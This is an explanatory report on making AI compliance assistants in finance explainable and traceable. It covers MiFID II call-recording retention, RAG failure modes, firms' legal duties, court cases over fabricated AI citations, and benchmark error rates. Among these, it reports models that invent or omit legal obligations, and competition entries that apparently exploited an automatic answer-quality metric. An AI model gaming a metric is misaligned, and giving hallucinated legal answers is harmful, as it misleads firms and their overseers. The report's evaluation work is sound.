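# Explainability and Traceability Requirements for AI-Assisted Compliance and Legal Question Answering in Finance

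## What does it mean to explain or trace an AI answer to a compliance question?

Banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers operate under long rulebooks that change often, and their staff regularly have to find out what a particular rule requires. Some firms now give them an AI assistant for this. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The system first retrieves passages from a document collection, and the model then writes an answer from them.

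An answer about the law is of little use in a regulated firm unless someone can check it. Explainability and traceability both affect whether an answer can be checked, and a system can have one without the other. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get the reasons for an output in a form they can assess. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct later which sources, versions, settings and approvals produced an answer.

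People in several parts of a firm ask compliance questions. A broker may ask whether he can take an order on his own mobile phone, and he will act on the answer within minutes. A compliance officer asks which calls the firm must record, then turns the answer into a policy or a setting in the recording system. Lawyers ask when they draft client terms, and they quote the provision in their advice. Internal auditors may ask years later what the rule required on a past date, to judge whether the firm followed it.

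Some of these questions are narrow. A 2025 Q&A from the European Securities and Markets Authority, *Scope of the record keeping obligation of telephone conversations and electronic communications*, addresses whether a firm must record a call that only describes investment alternatives when the client cannot trade during it. Other questions need several provisions at once. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RegNLP in Action*, built a test set called ObliQA from 40 regulatory documents of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. They had GPT-4 write 27,869 questions and, for the broader ones, told it to imagine a compliance officer seeking clarity from the regulator. About a quarter of the questions draw on two to six passages, but that share reflects how the researchers grouped the rules, so it is a poor guide to what staff ask. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated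 Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say the typical question needs a handful of facts from different chapters.

### An example: how long to keep recorded calls

Suppose an EU investment firm asks how long it must keep recordings of calls in which clients place orders. The governing text is Article 16(7) of Directive 2014/65/EU (MiFID II). ESMA's online copy of the article, *Article 16 organisational requirements*, gives a period of five years, or up to seven if the competent authority (the firm's national supervisor) requests it. The directive binds member states, which must impose the duty on firms, so a full answer for a particular firm would also cite its national law.

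The article does not specify when the period starts, but ESMA's non-binding guidance, *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016), counts it from the date the record is created. The supervisor must make its request within the first five years, and no request can extend the period beyond seven years.

A 2026 attempt to amend the directive has not changed these rules. BILL's *Retail investor protection rules*, a legislative tracker page, shows that the retail investor protection proposal would have added paragraphs 3a and 7a to Article 16 and lists no change to paragraph 7. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that Parliament rejected its provisional deal with the Council in November. The file is now with the Council.

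A good answer to the firm's question would therefore read:

> A firm must keep each recording for five years from its creation, and for up to seven if the competent authority requests it within those five years. Directive 2014/65/EU, Article 16(7), last subparagraph, sets the two periods, and ESMA Q&A 1770 gives the starting point and the deadline for the request.

A plausible bad answer is shorter:

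> Keep the recordings for five years. After that the firm may delete them. Source: Directive 2014/65/EU, Article 16(7).

The bad answer cites the right article and gives a correct number, and for most recordings it would do no harm. But a firm that set up its archive this way would delete recordings its supervisor had asked it to keep, possibly during an investigation.

### From document to answer

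Outdated passages enter the document collection when the firm chooses its sources, before any model runs. The copy of *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) on the UK government's legislation website has had no amendments since 31 December 2020, so it lacks the reference to the EU's 2022 regulation on digital resilience that Article 16(4) now contains. Commentary goes out of date faster than legislation. In *The Retail Investment Strategy*, the law firm Matheson expected the new retail rules to be formally adopted and published in September 2026. An assistant that retrieved this note today would tell staff to prepare for a law that the European Parliament has voted down. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort RAG errors into sixteen types by the step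 that causes them, but they leave out faults in the collection, so a firm that relied only on their list would miss outdated sources.

The system next splits each document into chunks and indexes them. *An Auditable LLM-RAG Architecture for Financial Document Intelligence and Decision Support* (2026), a design from the University of Calabria, uses chunks of 768 tokens (words or parts of words), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 128 tokens. The index stores each chunk in at least two forms. One is its text, for keyword search, and the other is an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

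Splitting a document into chunks can separate the answer from the words needed to find it. Article 16(7) has nine subparagraphs, and the retention period is in the last. That sentence refers to "the records kept in accordance with this paragraph" and does not mention telephones or orders. If the splitter separates it from the other eight subparagraphs, a search for recordings of client order calls has few words to match. Leung and colleagues show the same problem with a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the retriever gave it a low score and did not return it.

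In the retrieval step, the system compares the question with the index and returns the closest chunks. This is hard with regulatory text because provisions in different chapters often use nearly the same words for different firms or situations. Deußer and colleagues measured how often the passage that answers an ObliQA question appeared in the first ten results. The rate was 26% of question-passage pairs for an off-the-shelf model trained on legal text, 68% for plain keyword search, and 77% when the researchers combined keyword search with their model, which they had tuned on regulatory questions. Even with the combined method, more than a fifth of the needed passages would not reach the model that writes the answer.

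Sometimes the retriever returns a rule that looks relevant but doesn't apply. For example, the National Bank of Belgium's page *Data and document retention* sets out a ten-year retention period under Belgian anti-money-laundering law. The page shares much of its vocabulary with the firm's question, but it gives one country's rule for another kind of record, so an assistant that relied on it would wrongly answer "ten years". In newer "agentic" systems, the language model chooses what to search for, so the search itself can also be wrong. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes sensible searches that fail to find the evidence from searches that were misdirected from the start, for instance because the model assumed the wrong entity.

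Most systems then rank the retrieved chunks again with a second, slower model and pass on only the best few. This step can also drop a needed passage. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the question was which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The system had retrieved the chunks containing each defendant's sentence, but one chunk fell below the cut-off, and the answer named the wrong defendant.

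During generation, the next step, the model can misread a passage or invent a claim. In a misreading, the right text was retrieved but the model got it wrong, for example by attaching a condition to the wrong party or dropping an exception. An invented claim has no basis in the retrieved text. Leung and colleagues describe a company whose documents covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. Asked how much the company had raised that December, the system answered that it had raised nothing, when it should have said that the documents did not settle the matter. The sentence "after that the firm may delete them" could arise in a similar way, if the model assumes that whatever the text does not mention is permitted.

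The split between errors in finding evidence and errors in writing the answer will vary from system to system. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) reports that 64.5% of the failures in a hand-checked set occurred after retrieval and ranking. The set contained only cases in which the search had retrieved the evidence, so the figure excludes failures in which the search missed it. It does show that a system can retrieve the right evidence and still answer badly.

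Finally, the system attaches citations, usually by having the model name the chunk each statement is based on. A citation can be wrong, and even a correct one can make a bad answer look authoritative, as the citation of Article 16(7) does above. Before showing the user an answer, some systems run a grounding check, in which a machine or person tests whether the sources support the answer's claims. A hallucination detector is an automated grounding check that outputs a label or score.

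### Grounded, hallucinated, wrong

Such checks work on claims, the smallest statements in an answer that can be checked on their own. A claim is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, and a hallucination if they contradict it or do not support it. Both terms describe how a claim relates to the retrieved text, so a grounded claim may still misstate the law.

A grounded claim can be false if its source is wrong. Smarsh's *Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MIFID II)*, a page by a vendor of archiving software, gives the retention period as five to seven years "depending on the jurisdiction", but under the directive the longer period depends on a request from the supervisor. If the firm's collection included that page, an assistant could repeat the mistake, cite its source accurately and pass a grounding check. A model may also produce the seven-year extension from its training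 when no retrieved passage mentions it. That claim would be true but still count as a hallucination, because nobody could verify it from the sources on the screen.

Omissions are harder to locate. Article 16(7) supports the first sentence of the bad answer, "keep the recordings for five years", but that sentence is incomplete. Gokhan and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a regulatory answer: the passages must support every sentence, they must contradict none, and the answer must cover every obligation in the passages. Testing each claim separately does not show whether an answer meets the third requirement.

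### Which thing needs explaining

People who ask for an explanation of "the AI" may mean one of three things. They may want to know why the language model's billions of internal numbers turn a given text into a given next word, which is a research problem and mostly concerns developers. They may want to understand the whole system: the documents it searches, how it splits and ranks them, the model that writes the answer, and how often the result is wrong. People who approve the assistant for use need to understand this, as does an auditor examining the assistant itself. Or they may want to know how a single answer was justified, including which version of which provision it rests on and how the wording leads to the conclusion.

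Compliance users mostly need an explanation of the individual answer, because they act on that answer. An officer who is about to set a deletion date learns little from knowing that the retriever finds 77% of the relevant passages. She needs to know whether this answer is correct, which she can check by reading the last subparagraph of Article 16(7).

An experiment by Deußer and colleagues shows that a system's score can fail to reveal faults in its answers. They tested a compact language model on ObliQA questions with and without retrieved passages, and scored the results from 0 to 1 on a standard measure of answer quality. The model scored 0.668 with passages and 0.657 without them, on small samples of 150 and 132 questions. A buyer who saw only these scores would have thought the two systems nearly equal. But when the researchers read the answers written without passages, they found plausible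 prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. They conclude that the main benefit of retrieval in their setting is that a reader can trace an answer to a specific provision. They base this on the nature of compliance work and did not test it with compliance staff, though it is hard to see how a firm could defend a retention policy without being able to do so.

A quoted provision gives a reason to accept the answer, but it does not show how the model produced it. The model may have generated "five years" from memory and added the citation afterwards. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and a citation is not guaranteed to be faithful. Faithfulness matters less than it may seem for the retention question, since the officer can compare the answer with the article however the model produced it.

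### One without the other

If the assistant gives the good answer, displays the sentence from Article 16(7) beside it and links to ESMA's website, the officer can follow and check the reasoning, so the answer is explainable. But if the firm stores none of this, the answer is not traceable. When an auditor asks two years later why the archive deletes recordings when it does, nobody can show what the officer saw. The web page may have changed by then, the vendor may have replaced the model, and asking the question again may produce a different answer.

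An assistant might reply only "five years" while the firm logs the question, the document versions, the retrieved chunks with their scores, the model's settings and the name of the person who approved the reply. The firm can then reconstruct the event, but the officer who reads the reply still has no reason to believe it, and a list of chunk numbers and similarity scores would not give her one.

*An Auditable LLM-RAG Architecture for Financial Document Intelligence and Decision Support* describes a system meant to provide both. The system's answers cite individual document chunks, and it records the path from the uploaded document to the final output, including failed steps. The paper distinguishes between provenance, which is the stored record, traceability, which is the link from a claim back to its evidence and processing steps, and auditability, which is the ability to inspect and reproduce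 that path. Its experiments show that such a system can be built, but the paper notes that they do not show better compliance outcomes.

Traceability also helps a firm find out why an answer is wrong. The bad answer on call recordings looks the same whether the splitter cut the sentence in two, the search returned an old commentary, or the model received the full sentence but left out its second half. With a log, the firm can identify which step failed, correct it, and look for other answers with the same fault.

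## Why do regulated firms require justifications that can be traced?

Logs help engineers repair an AI assistant, but most of the pressure to keep them comes from elsewhere in the firm. Financial firms must follow the law whatever tools they use, and they must show afterwards that they did. The requirement for AI answers to cite their sources follows from older duties, some binding and some only guidance, though no law discussed in this section states it expressly. Firms fill the gaps with their own policies.

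### The firm stays responsible

If a firm breaks a rule because an AI assistant gave a wrong answer, the firm is still in breach. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for complying with financial law. Brokers in the United States are in a similar position. FINRA (2025), the self-regulatory body that oversees them, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, warning that these tools "can implicate rules regarding supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The report is guidance, but the rules it refers to are binding.

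Many firms would like to share responsibility for harm caused by AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 firms, vendors and authorities about who should be primarily accountable when AI causes harm. The regulated firm was chosen by 38% of authorities but only 18% of financial firms, which most often preferred to decide case by case. These opinions do not change the legal position.

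A firm may recover little of its losses from the vendor. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Firms have good reason to check an AI system's answers, but they often know little about the system itself. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, was completed by about 100 firms. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 24% of firms had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Citations let such firms test the product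 one answer at a time, without the vendor's help.

### A named manager answers for it

Under UK law, senior managers can also be personally responsible for a firm's breaches. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority to act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Because a manager cannot read every answer an AI assistant gives, she needs the firm's records to show that someone chose the sources with care and that reviewers sampled the answers and followed up the errors they found.

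It also has to be clear who the manager is. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary of the previous UK survey, reports that 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, but that most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. When responsibility is that spread out, a log of who approved what may be the only way to find out who made a decision.

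For fifteen years, American banks worked under SR 11-7, supervisory guidance on model risk management that called for each model to have a named owner and an independent validator. The guidance that replaced it in April 2026 excludes generative AI, so whether an AI assistant has a named owner now depends largely on the bank's own policy. The *American Banker* piece predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge these systems, and it advises banks to be ready to name an individual owner rather than a committee or function.

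### Showing the basis later

Supervisors and auditors often look at a decision years after the firm made it. Article 16(6) of MiFID II requires investment firms to keep records of their services, activities and transactions that let the supervisor check whether they met their obligations. It is less clear whether this covers a question that an employee typed into an internal assistant. A supervisor probably has no use for an answer that nobody acted on, but if the firm used the answer to decide when its archive deletes recordings, it will struggle to justify that setting without a record of the answer.

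FINRA's guidance is more specific. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by another law firm, Debevoise, mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" and recording which model version was used.

Compliance staff are unsure how much AI output to keep. ACA Group's *2025 AI Benchmarking Report* (2025) surveyed 244 people, mostly at asset managers and private-markets firms, and found that 48% had faced regulatory uncertainty when they brought AI into compliance work. ACA, a compliance consultancy, lists the documentation of AI outputs among the open questions. A firm that logs every answer is therefore often doing more than the law clearly requires.

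### Giving others something to challenge

EU law requires investment firms to have a compliance function that works independently of the business, and US guidance on models has long called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can force a change. Both work better when an answer cites its source, because a reviewer can then dispute a particular reading of the provision instead of researching the question from scratch.

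Once someone names a source, challenging it takes little expertise, as a dispute in Qatar shows. In QICDRC's *Jonathan David Sheppard v Jillion LLC* (2025), a judgment of the Qatar Financial Centre's court, the defendant's lawyer had cited two earlier cases, one supposedly between Doha Bank and KPMG. As Chambers' *QFC Court confronts fake cases in landmark AI judgment* recounts, the claimant, who had no lawyer, could not find one of the cases and asked the court to make the other side supply its official citation. The court's registry then ordered copies of both cases. The lawyer replied that he could not open the judgments on the court's website and asked the court to disregard them. When he had to explain himself in a witness statement, he blamed copy-paste errors and "wrong research".

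Auditors and validators need the retrieved passages and the logs as well as the citation. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience validating AI systems at financial institutions, points out that a correct-looking answer can hide a policy violation or a misused tool that a validator will see only in those records. The paper also warns against being reassured when several AI judges approve an answer, because they may all miss the same error. The text of the regulation is a better check because no model wrote it.

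### Finding every affected answer

If the Council and Parliament agree to amend Article 16 of MiFID II, the firm would need to know which earlier answers relied on the old text and who acted on them. A search will find most of these answers if each answer record lists the provisions and document versions behind it. Otherwise, someone has to ask staff what they remember. The same search works when a source turns out to be wrong, as with the vendor page that misdescribed the seven-year period.

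A search for answers that cited the amended provision will miss any old answers that a new rule has made incomplete, because they don't cite that rule. To find those, the firm has to search the stored questions by topic.

Changes to the model create similar work. A new version may score better on benchmarks but cite sources differently or refuse different questions. Payzun and colleagues recommend that firms rerun accepted cases and known failures after every such change, which a firm can do only if it has kept them. This use of records is based mainly on guidance and the firm's own policy. The law applies less directly, in that a firm that learns it has been following a wrong answer must still change its conduct to comply with the rule.

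### What compliance staff worry about

In ACA's 2025 survey, 55% of respondents put hallucination among their top three AI risks, six points more than in 2024. ACA uses the word for any incorrect or misleading output. Only 28% had a programme for testing outputs. According to ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), a press release on the following year's survey, that share has risen to 38%, and most firms use human review.

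Financial firms worry less about explainability than their supervisors and vendors do. In a survey on AI in risk and compliance, reported in RegTech Analyst's *Vendors and FIs diverge most sharply on the explainability challenge*, 43% of 300 decision-makers at financial institutions named transparency and explainability as a main concern, compared with 72% of 100 vendors. The institutions were more concerned about whether the models perform reliably (51%). In the Cambridge survey, 56% of authorities ranked opaque models among their top five risks, compared with 37% of firms.

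Both surveys covered AI in general, including credit and fraud models, so they are only indirect evidence about assistants that answer legal questions. They suggest that firms care more about getting a correct answer than about having it explained, though the two are hard to separate in compliance work.

### Documented harm

Few cases of harm in finance are public, and the clearest ones come from litigation. A Kuwaiti businessman, Hamad Al Haroun, sued Qatar National Bank in England for £89.4 million over a financing agreement. In June 2025, senior judges in the Divisional Court considered his case in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two sets of proceedings in which lawyers had used, or seemed to have used, generative AI to write material they did not check. Later that month Al Haroun, by then representing himself, lost his claim in the High Court in *Hamad Al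 Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor* (2025). *Qatar National Bank Beats £89M Claim Over Share Deal* (Dourou, 2025) reports that the judge remarked on his "hallucinatory" references to cases that did not exist.

Here someone else had used the AI, and the harm to the bank was presumably the time its lawyers spent on authorities that nobody could produce. The Qatar judgment is even less relevant, since a court in a financial centre also hears disputes that have little to do with finance.

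Broader figures do not help much. The *American Banker* piece cites a report that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but that count covers every industry and starts before the release of ChatGPT, when there was very little generative AI to sue over.

None of these cases involves a firm that broke a rule because its own assistant misled it. Their absence is weak evidence that this has not happened, because a firm has no reason to publish such a mistake, and a supervisor who found the deleted recordings might record a breach of the retention rule without mentioning AI. For now, the argument for traceable answers is based much more on firms' existing duties than on documented harm.

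### Do firms ask more of machines than of people?

A compliance officer who says that records must be kept for "five years, or seven if the supervisor asks" may be answering from memory and only look up the article afterwards to cite it. Nobody can inspect her reasoning, and her own account of it may be a reconstruction. Firms rely on advice like this every day, so it can seem unfair to reject an AI assistant for doing the same thing.

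The usual reply is that a firm can question a human adviser and hold her to account, and that people do not all make the same mistake. Both points have some merit, though less than their defenders tend to assume.

A colleague under questioning can admit that she never checked the national law, or that she had a different kind of record in mind. An AI assistant can also answer follow-up questions, but its reply is newly generated text that may be unrelated to how it produced the first answer. Questioning people is not fully reliable either. The Qatar court could question the lawyer, but his story changed between his first reply and his witness statement, and it was his failure to produce the judgments that exposed him.

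An officer who gives careless advice may lose her job, so she has a reason to check it first. Software faces no such penalty, but the person who decides to act on its answer can also lose her job. In the Al Haroun case, the Divisional Court was concerned with the conduct of the lawyers, who had a duty to check what they put before a judge. Holding people accountable in this way is fair only if they had a practical means of checking, which is a reason to require citations.

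The claim about uniform errors has the least evidence. It is plausible because 76% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey use OpenAI's models, so a misreading common to those models could appear in many firms at once. But people also copy mistakes, and a single mistaken memo can become policy and mislead a whole firm for years. ACA also notes that an AI tool can give two different answers when asked the same question twice. Testing the claim would require comparing human and machine errors on the same regulatory questions.

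Deloitte's *AI adoption in financial institutions* gives a better reason for treating generated documents differently from an expert's memo. Readers of the memo could assume that its author was competent. Deloitte argues that this assumption no longer holds for generated documents, so they need much closer review. A language model writes fluently even when it gets the law wrong, whereas a weak human adviser's memo is often weak too.

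The objection is valid against requiring the assistant to reveal exactly what produced its answer, because no firm asks that of its lawyers. But firms already expect lawyers to quote the provision they rely on and to put their advice in writing, so the objection does not hold against requiring sources and a stored record.

### Can the demand go too far?

Some people in banking think that explanation and validation requirements keep useful tools out. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion piece in *American Banker*, argues that full testing before deployment is close to impossible when vendors update their models continuously. In its cybersecurity example, attackers probably already have AI that finds software vulnerabilities, so a bank becomes less safe if it excludes such tools because its validation process was built for credit-loss models. Even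 the earlier *American Banker* piece, which calls for more governance, acknowledges that rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing careful deployment.

Neither piece counts the tools that banks have blocked, and the cybersecurity example does not apply well to legal questions. A security team can test a reported vulnerability by trying to exploit it, but a compliance officer has no such test for whether a retention period is lawful, so she needs the legal text.

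The complaint is stronger against technical explanations of how a model works. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of vendors rated their financial clients as having little or no expertise in the methods that produce them. A firm that insisted on such explanations would delay the assistant for material that most of its compliance staff could not use.

Citations also have drawbacks. In ACA's 2025 survey, 70% of compliance chiefs said efficiency was their main goal in adopting AI, but an officer who reads the cited provision every time saves only the time spent searching for it. An assistant allowed to answer only from a supporting passage will also decline questions the rules don't cover, which are often the ones staff most want help with.

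Payzun and colleagues would match the amount of evidence to how the AI is used. Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* takes a similar approach, suggesting lighter testing for support functions than for investment decisions. Under this approach, an employee who asks where to find a form needs only a link, while an answer that sets the deletion date for recorded calls needs both a citation and a stored record.

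## How often do assistants get regulatory questions wrong?

Published tests of how often assistants get regulatory questions wrong give very different results. The best systems failed about one in ten questions about the EU AI Act. Two large models that answered European banking questions from memory scored little more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy. These results cannot be compared directly because the tests differed in their questions, in whether the system could look anything up, and in how strictly the researchers marked the answers. None of the tests described here examined a financial firm's own assistant working on the firm's own documents.

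### Finding the right rule in Abu Dhabi

ObliQA, the test set on Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) rules, is most useful for measuring retrieval. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *RIRAG*, the final version of their paper, how they gave GPT-4 a passage containing an obligation and asked for a realistic question that the passage implicitly answered. For broader questions, they grouped the rules under 69 topics and gave GPT-4 random selections from a group. A small language model then compared each question with its passages, and the researchers dropped the passages it classified as conflicting with the question.

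ADGM experts reviewed 991 of the questions and accepted almost all of them as ones they would expect to receive. They had more doubts about the passages, marking 87% of the 1,847 they checked as relevant and another 9% as on the right subject but not directly answering the question. A retriever scores lower if it leaves out one of those indirect passages, even though a user might not notice the omission.

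In the 2025 RIRAG shared task, a research competition built on ObliQA, teams had to find the ten most relevant passages for each question and then write an answer. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes the entry that came fourth in retrieval. It combined keyword search with two commercial embedding models, one specialised in law and one in finance. On ObliQA's public test questions, this search put 81% of the needed passages in the top ten. On the organisers' 446 hidden questions, the figure was 69%, even though the team had added a model to re-rank the results.

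The hidden questions were probably harder because more of them need several passages. In the 446-question evaluation set that Gokhan and colleagues describe, which appears to be the same set, 59% of questions draw on two or more passages, compared with 24% in ObliQA as a whole. If a system finds each passage 69% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all three passages for a three-passage question only about a third of the time.

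Scores from the answer-writing half of the competition are weak evidence about error rates. One of the Athens team's entries simply copied sentences stating obligations from the retrieved passages. It scored 0.947 out of 1 on RePASs, the competition's automatic measure of answer quality, while answers by human experts had scored 0.859. Two other teams scored above 0.97, and Chasandras and colleagues suspect that entries which beat the experts may have exploited the measure in a similar way.

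Deußer and colleagues, whose combined search found 77% of the needed passages, used a stricter version of ObliQA. In the original version, training and test questions came from the same documents, so a retriever could train on a passage it later had to find. They assigned each document entirely to training or to testing. To do so, they had to discard 989 question-passage pairs from questions that need several passages, which probably made the test easier in that respect. They also used the same questions to decide how long to train the retriever and to report its score, so the 77% may be slightly too high. E5-large-v2, a larger general-purpose model that they did not tune, reached 76%.

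They then tested how well five small models wrote answers from the retrieved passages. The models had 2 to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), small enough for a firm to run on its own hardware if it cannot send confidential questions to an outside provider. The researchers managed to train three of the models further on a few hundred example answers, and the automatic scores of all three rose. But on questions about Australian law, mostly court judgments, two of the three did worse than before the training. A firm that operates under several regulatory regimes should therefore expect to prepare training examples for each one.

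The Australian questions also show that good retrieval is not enough. They usually name the case they ask about, and the search found the right passage 92% of the time. Yet by the automatic measure, every model contradicted its sources more often than on the Abu Dhabi questions. Some of these contradictions are measurement errors, because a judgment sets out arguments that the court later rejects, and a correct summary will contradict them.

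### Answering from memory

Both halves of the Abu Dhabi test start from model-generated questions. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,868 real questions submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) and 270 submitted to ESMA, with the official replies as the correct answers. These questions are probably harder than the ones staff ask day to day, since a firm has little reason to write to an EU authority when the text of the rule clearly answers its question.

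Two openly available models with 70 billion parameters each, Llama-3.3 and Apertus, answered without retrieving any passages, though the legal act each question concerned was given in the prompt. Three other models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the official replies.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Completeness | Topic coherence | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
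| Llama-3.3, EBA | 2.40 | 2.32 | 4.57 | 3.29 |
| Apertus, EBA | 2.13 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 2.89 |
| Llama-3.3, ESMA | 2.27 | 2.11 | 4.47 | 3.14 |
| Apertus, ESMA | 1.94 | 1.86 | 4.12 | 2.48 |

An accuracy mark of 2 means that the answer contains several substantive errors and a partly wrong conclusion. The models nearly always stayed on topic, so a reader who judged the answers by their relevance would have trusted them far too much. Because the models had no documents to search, none of these errors came from retrieval. The results are a reason not to let a model answer from memory, but they do not show how often a RAG assistant would fail on the same questions.

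The judges' marks are less reliable for citations than for accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 for accuracy. For citation quality, one pair scored 0.014, barely above chance.

A second experiment suggests that the judges took a long list of references as a sign of quality. Rakhmasari and colleagues trained a much smaller Llama model in four different ways and tested each version on 100 new questions. The judges gave their highest marks to a version trained to imitate good answers, which cited about five sources per answer while the other three cited fewer than two. The researchers also compared the citations with those in the official replies, using a fixed rule instead of a judge. On that measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the version the judges preferred scored 0.181, the lowest of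 the four and below the untrained model's 0.245.

One question was whether EU payment law requires strong customer authentication when someone pays by invoice using a credit line. The official reply is yes. The version the judges preferred gave a 415-word answer with seven citations but treated the point as not covered by the law, while another version answered correctly in 24 words. The judges rated the long answer higher for citation quality. The fixed rule also has a weakness, since it counts citing a relevant provision as an error if the official reply did not cite it.

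### The EU AI Act challenge

The best results come from a test outside financial regulation. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a challenge run by regenold, a German company that employs the authors and paid for the work. Company experts prepared 110 questions about the EU AI Act. For each one, they listed up to five points that a correct answer must contain and, separately, the articles or annexes it should cite.

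The organisers approached about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to enter an assistant. The organisers added three general-purpose systems for comparison. Two used OpenAI's gpt-5.5, one with web search and the other with a basic RAG set-up that supplied five excerpts from the Act. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 checked the answers against the list of points, and a program compared the citations with the expected ones. The table shows the share of questions where the system's answer contained every required point, and the share of expected provisions that it cited down to the right paragraph.

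| System | Answers with every required point | Expected provisions cited |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with basic RAG | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Undisclosed model with built-in search | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 66.0% |

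Virgolin and colleagues conclude that two of the five specialist assistants, from Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, outperformed all the general-purpose systems. They base this on an overall score that also includes brevity, few surplus citations, professional tone and speed. On correctness alone, the best specialist beat gpt-5.5 with basic RAG by about one question in 110. But the two leading specialists cited the right paragraph somewhat more often, which matters to a compliance officer who has to look it up.

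Correct answers were only weakly associated with correct citations (a correlation of 0.18), so a buyer needs to test both. Tone did not indicate either, since 99% of the answers passed on tone, including nearly all of those from the weakest systems.

In a second round, the organisers placed each question after a long scripted conversation, then told the assistant that its answer might contain hallucinations and counted the score for its second attempt. Ansvar AI and Pharos Labs each lost about three points, while the undisclosed search model gained almost six. Telling an assistant to reconsider may therefore improve a poor answer, but it can also lead a good system to change a correct one.

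Some of the recorded failures are debatable. The question systems failed most often was whether an AI system counts as high-risk if it only structures or deduplicates information for a use on the Act's high-risk list. The answer key required a clear "no", and the judge rejected "not necessarily". But according to the organisers' own scripted conversation, the exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not cover systems that profile people, so "not necessarily" looks like the better answer.

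Other failures are real omissions. One question was whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026. Pharos Labs' answer mentioned systems meant for public authorities but left out the large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X. The bad answer about call recordings was also incomplete.

The answer key also reflects the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. An amendment with new deadlines took effect on 27 July, while the organisers were still testing entrants, so an assistant that used the amended text could have lost marks for correct answers.

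A human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judge's decisions that the organisers sampled. However, the judge checked only whether an answer contained the points on the list. An answer that included all of them plus a false statement could still pass, so the true error rate may be higher than the table suggests.

### Errors with the right passage in hand

The AI Act challenge cannot show whether a wrong answer came from the system's search or from how it wrote the answer. The organisers did not ask entrants to disclose what their systems had retrieved, because developers treat that information as a trade secret. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) removed the search by giving each model the passage that contains the answer.

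IndiaFinBench is a test of 406 questions on rules from India's securities regulator and central bank. An annotator with experience of these rules wrote the questions from 34 documents. Some ask for a threshold or a calculation, and others ask which version of a rule was in force on a given date or whether two passages contradict each other. Twelve models were tested, from small ones that run on a home computer to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

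Pall marked the same answers in two ways. The models got between 75% and 90% right when he compared the text of each answer with the answer key, and between 87% and 95% when another AI model judged the answers. The text comparison can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, for instance if the answer is "19,000 crore" and the key has "Rs. 19,000 crore". The choice of method also changed which model scored best. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last in the text comparison, but the AI judge accepted 94% of its answers that the comparison had marked wrong.

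By the more generous count, these models misread or miscalculated in 5% to 13% of cases even when given the right passage. In the Abu Dhabi tests, good retrievers missed between a fifth and a third of the needed passages. This suggests firms with large rulebooks will often gain more from improving the search than from buying a better model. The comparison is rough, because the tests use different rules and a missing passage does not always lead to a wrong answer. The AI Act results fit this interpretation, since a basic search did well with only one law to look through.

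Pall also had one person without specialist knowledge answer 60 of the medium and hard questions, and they got 80% right. After Pall corrected for the number of comparisons, the differences between this score and those of the twelve models were not statistically significant. Because the result comes from one non-specialist, it does not show how a trained compliance officer would compare.

### Two older figures

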